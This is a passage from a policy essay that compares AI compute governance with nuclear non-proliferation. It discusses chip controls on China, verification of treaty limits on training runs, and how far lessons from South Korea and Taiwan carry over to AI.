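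Whether an offer of chips is a threat depends on what the state would have had without it. A government that already buys chips freely, and is told that sales will stop unless it signs, is in the position of South Korea in 1975. A government that could not otherwise get the chips is closer to Sweden, which could refuse cheap American fuel and be no worse off. The second position can turn into the first once a state's hospitals and companies depend on foreign chips, because the supplier can then threaten to withdraw them.

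### What AI latency consists of

AI latency, by analogy with nuclear latency, is how quickly a state could train a model beyond an agreed limit if it chose to. One of its five parts is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

| Part | Can inspectors count it? | Can anyone remove it? | Can inspectors check its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
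| Chips | Yes in large data centres, doubtful for groups of about 1,000 or fewer | Yes | Yes, with people or sensors on site |
| Chip factories | Yes, there are few advanced ones | Yes, and rebuilding takes years | Yes |
| Stored model weights | No, since each copy is only a file | Not once copies have spread | Only where the owner declares them |
| Trained staff | Roughly | No, but other jobs can draw them away | Partly, through interviews and employment records |
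| Published methods | No | No | Only in training runs that the owner declares |

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Chips are arguably more like centrifuges, because they do the work that produces the model weights, as centrifuges do the work that produces enriched uranium. That work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, much as enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU). Like centrifuges, the same chips can be used to serve customers or to break the limit.

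Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed, and would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. The last column below extends this calculation to larger groups, assuming the chips work together without losing efficiency.

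| Number of H100s | How easily others could find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Hard, but no duty to declare them | 2 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably possible | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | Under 3 hours |

A large data centre could therefore cross the legal limit about as fast as Germany's Gronau plant could, in theory, turn reactor fuel into uranium for a bomb. The comparison overstates the danger, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. A run a thousand times larger would occupy 100,000 chips for about four months, long enough for on-site inspectors to notice.

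Physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium for a bomb, so the figure of about 5,000 SWU has not fallen. But the computing needed for a given level of AI capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year as methods have improved, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and 16 chips could complete that smaller run in a week. The draft therefore also bans some research, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty never did.

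A state that handed over its AI model weights could keep an identical copy, whereas Sweden no longer had the plutonium it shipped to the United States.

Chip factories are the easiest part to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for them. Taiwan could not easily sign an AI treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it does for its reactors. Existing chips lose much of their value within a few years, while plutonium lasts for millennia, so cutting off new supplies would gradually weaken a state without chip factories.

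People are harder to control than machines, but there are relatively few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of them critical. They propose that inspectors interview such people and track their employment. Taiwan's nuclear institute kept its trained staff after 1977 and later resumed weapons work, so the human part of latency deserves as much attention as the machines.

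### Chip controls and China's own chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Washington sees a risk of diversion.

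China's chip industry has meanwhile grown quickly. In an Associated Press story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips had more than half of the market by July 2026, although Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models.

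Chinese companies can now train large models without American chips. The food delivery company Meituan trained one in June 2026 with 50,000 domestic chips, and China Telecom trained one with 8,192 Huawei chips, according to the Korean news report *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026). But the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, called the shortage of computing power the greatest constraint on its newest model.

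Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls, firmly enforced | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

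Strict controls widen the gap in every column. But if they also caused China's chip output to grow fast, and it would grow slowly without them, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, by Rhodium Group's numbers. Rhodium does not claim that controls have this effect.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies have hedged against US controls on AI chips. They bought Nvidia's chips while they could. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that some Chinese chip designers turned to domestic suppliers after the US tightened its rules in November. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a study that concluded earlier controls had helped China remove bottlenecks in its supply chain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued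 that controls speed up China's self-reliance, but Nvidia would profit from looser ones.

On the other reading, Beijing would have built the industry anyway. It set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year, before the controls of 2022. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China again, Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips. That could mean it had wanted self-reliance all along, or that it had come to expect another cut-off after the first.

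The two readings are compatible. Beijing probably wanted its own chips from the start, and the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy them. South Korea's weapons program also began before the threats.

Chip controls are only indirect evidence about restraint, because China has not promised to limit its AI and Washington has not offered to lift the controls if it does. Building chip factories therefore breaks no commitment and cannot count as hedging against one. A better nuclear parallel is the American decision in 1946 to stop sharing nuclear information with Britain, which then built its own bomb.

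### Two states under the same limit

Suppose that two states sign the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each owns 50,000 H100s, all imported, and has no advanced chip factory. They are equally rich, fear the same neighbour and are equally keen to have the most capable AI. The first signs because its supplier threatens to cut off its chips, and the second because the supplier guarantees it a steady supply. The four signs of nuclear hedging have the following equivalents in AI.

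| Sign | What inspectors would look for | Under threat of denial | With guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plants | Chip factories, orders for lithography machines, more chips than civilian users need | Strong reason to build a factory | Less reason to build one, but a growing stock of chips |
| 2. Secret work | Missing chips, unexplained electricity use, hidden copies of weights | More reason to hide chips before a cut-off | Less reason, unless it doubts the guarantee |
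| 3. Statements and papers | Plans or budgets for training a larger model at short notice | Private plans more likely than public ones | Plans may exist if ministers expect the limit to collapse |
| 4. Limits beyond the minimum | Chips hosted abroad, open training records, shut-off switches under joint control | Counts only if the supplier did not demand it | Counts if the state offered it freely |

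The third and fourth columns are predictions. The nuclear cases support them only loosely, mainly through the contrast between Japan's large, inspected plants and South Korea's small, undeclared experiments.

The first sign could easily mislead inspectors. After five years the state with guaranteed access might have far more chips than the threatened one, just as the Netherlands has far more enrichment capacity than South Korea. A factory in the threatened state would also have an innocent explanation, since any government that had nearly lost its supply would want another source. Inspectors would learn more by comparing the factory's planned output with civilian demand and asking whether the state would accept joint ownership.

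Missing chips would be stronger evidence. If either state falsely reported 2 per cent of its chips as scrapped, it would keep 1,000 chips, enough to reach the limit in about 12 days and possibly too few for anyone to find. The draft treaty guards against this by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. At declared sites, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, measure power use and rerun some of the computing jobs the owner had reported.

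In practice, a selection effect would make the comparison harder to interpret, because the supplier would probably threaten the state whose weapons program was already advancing quickly and offer the guarantee to the state it trusted.

### Lessons that depend on conditions

If a government depends on foreign chips and fears abandonment or defeat, pressure on it should come with reassurance. That combination worked better in South Korea than threats without reassurance did in Taiwan. For AI, reassurance could mean a lasting supply of chips, protection, and proof that the government's rivals obey the same limit. The supplier would do better to threaten to stop selling chips than to threaten to end the alliance, and it would have to keep selling once the government complied. This advice is based on only two countries. The threats would also be unnecessary for a government with no ambition to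 train the models the limit covers.

If a state stops only because someone forced it to, inspectors should watch it more closely afterwards. In Taiwan, it took an informant to expose the resumed work. The draft treaty protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not do. The draft's rule for surprise inspections is weaker, because they need the consent of every member of the governing council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. A state would also have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. It would struggle to move thousands of chips in that time but could easily copy a model and erase the original.

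A state's restraint may last only as long as the pressure or the shortage of chips if the rivalry that made it want powerful AI continues. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would require a year's notice of withdrawal, compared with three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and make a departing state surrender its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. It would also cap chip production and restrict sales of factory equipment even between members, so that no state could build up an industry under the treaty and then leave. But a government determined to leave might refuse to hand anything over, and the others would then have to use force or give way.

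### How far the analogy reaches

AI has far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe acknowledges. This gives a chip supplier more leverage than a seller of reactors had, because a cut-off would hurt hospitals, banks and factories as well as the government's AI projects. For the same reason, a cut-off would cause more resentment and give almost any state a respectable reason to build its own chip industry, which would need less justification than a small country's reprocessing plant did.

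The ease of copying also limits what a coerced halt can achieve. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025, and they had published the weights of many. The draft restricts further training but does not try to recall these models. Nuclear secrets also leaked, as when A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. But Pakistan then had to spend years building the machines, whereas someone who steals a model can use it at once on rented or existing chips. Pressure would therefore work best before a dangerous model exists.

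South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they needed American credit, fuel and protection. The strongest objection to applying their example to AI is that the two leading powers, the United States and China, do not depend on each other in that way. China's remaining need for foreign chips gives Washington some leverage, but that leverage shrinks as Chinese factories improve. O'Keefe conceded that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken an alliance-led scheme unless China could join. Scher and colleagues' draft makes the two powers joint enforcers, so it depends on both wanting the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on each side's ability to wreck the other's data centres, which resembles Cold War deterrence more than American pressure on an ally.

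The nuclear comparison better fits countries that import their chips and rely on the United States for protection, such as South Korea, Japan and the Gulf monarchies. It fits Taiwan and the Netherlands less well, because the United States now depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines and had no such dependence in the 1970s.
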